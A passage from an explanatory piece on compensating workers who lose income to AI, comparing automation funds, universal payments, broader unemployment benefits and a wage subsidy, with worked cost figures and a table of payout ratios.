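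Employers and unions could also run schemes. In the 1960s, they negotiated automation funds that helped displaced workers. At the meatpacking company Armour, the fund's leaders learned from early failures and combined retraining with help to relocate. Such funds can respond quickly to the needs of a particular workforce, but they depend on a union and an employer that stays in business.

### Paying everyone

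Universal payments don't require recipients to prove that AI harmed them. They reach graduates who were never hired, illustrators whose rates have halved and office workers who got no raise. But most of the money may go to people who have lost nothing.

In the earlier example, repaying five million displaced workers $20,000 each cost $100 billion a year. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so giving each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion, or about $650,000 per displaced worker, and each displaced worker would still be $8,000 short. Many people would get back roughly what they paid in additional taxes, so the net burden would be smaller than $3.2 trillion. But as the example with AI builders showed, the taxes needed to pay everyone may discourage so much work that the losers' income can't be fully restored.

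The comparison changes if the losses are widespread. The next table shows how much a government has to spend on equal payments for each dollar that reaches someone who has lost.

| Share of recipients who have lost | Paid out for each $1 that reaches a loser |
|---|---|
| 2% | $50 |
| 20% | $5 |
| 50% | $2 |
| 90% | $1.11 |

If AI displaces workers in a few occupations, universal payments are a very expensive way to compensate them. If it lowers nearly everyone's wage, as in the theorem or in Korinek and Suh's scenarios of full automation, checking each claim would save little money and would exclude many people whose wages had fallen.

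Between these extremes, a government could give the same help to everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason. In 1973, President Nixon proposed replacing TAA with better unemployment benefits for all. Leibenluft favours providing most of the help for AI's losers in this way, with additional support for those who face unusual harm. He argues that it would be perverse to treat someone who loses a well-paid job to AI much more generously than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. These payments would reach the four laid-off workers in the earlier example without an investigation, but they would not reach the other 96.

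A wage subsidy like the one in Dixit and Norman's scheme would match the theorem's loss most closely. It requires an estimate of how far the wage has fallen, but no proof of who has lost. A subsidy of about 5.3% would bring the new wage of $47,500 back to $50,000 for everyone in work. It would cost $245,000 in the first year, and another $100,000 would cover the six months the four workers spent unemployed. Together these would repay the whole $345,000 loss.
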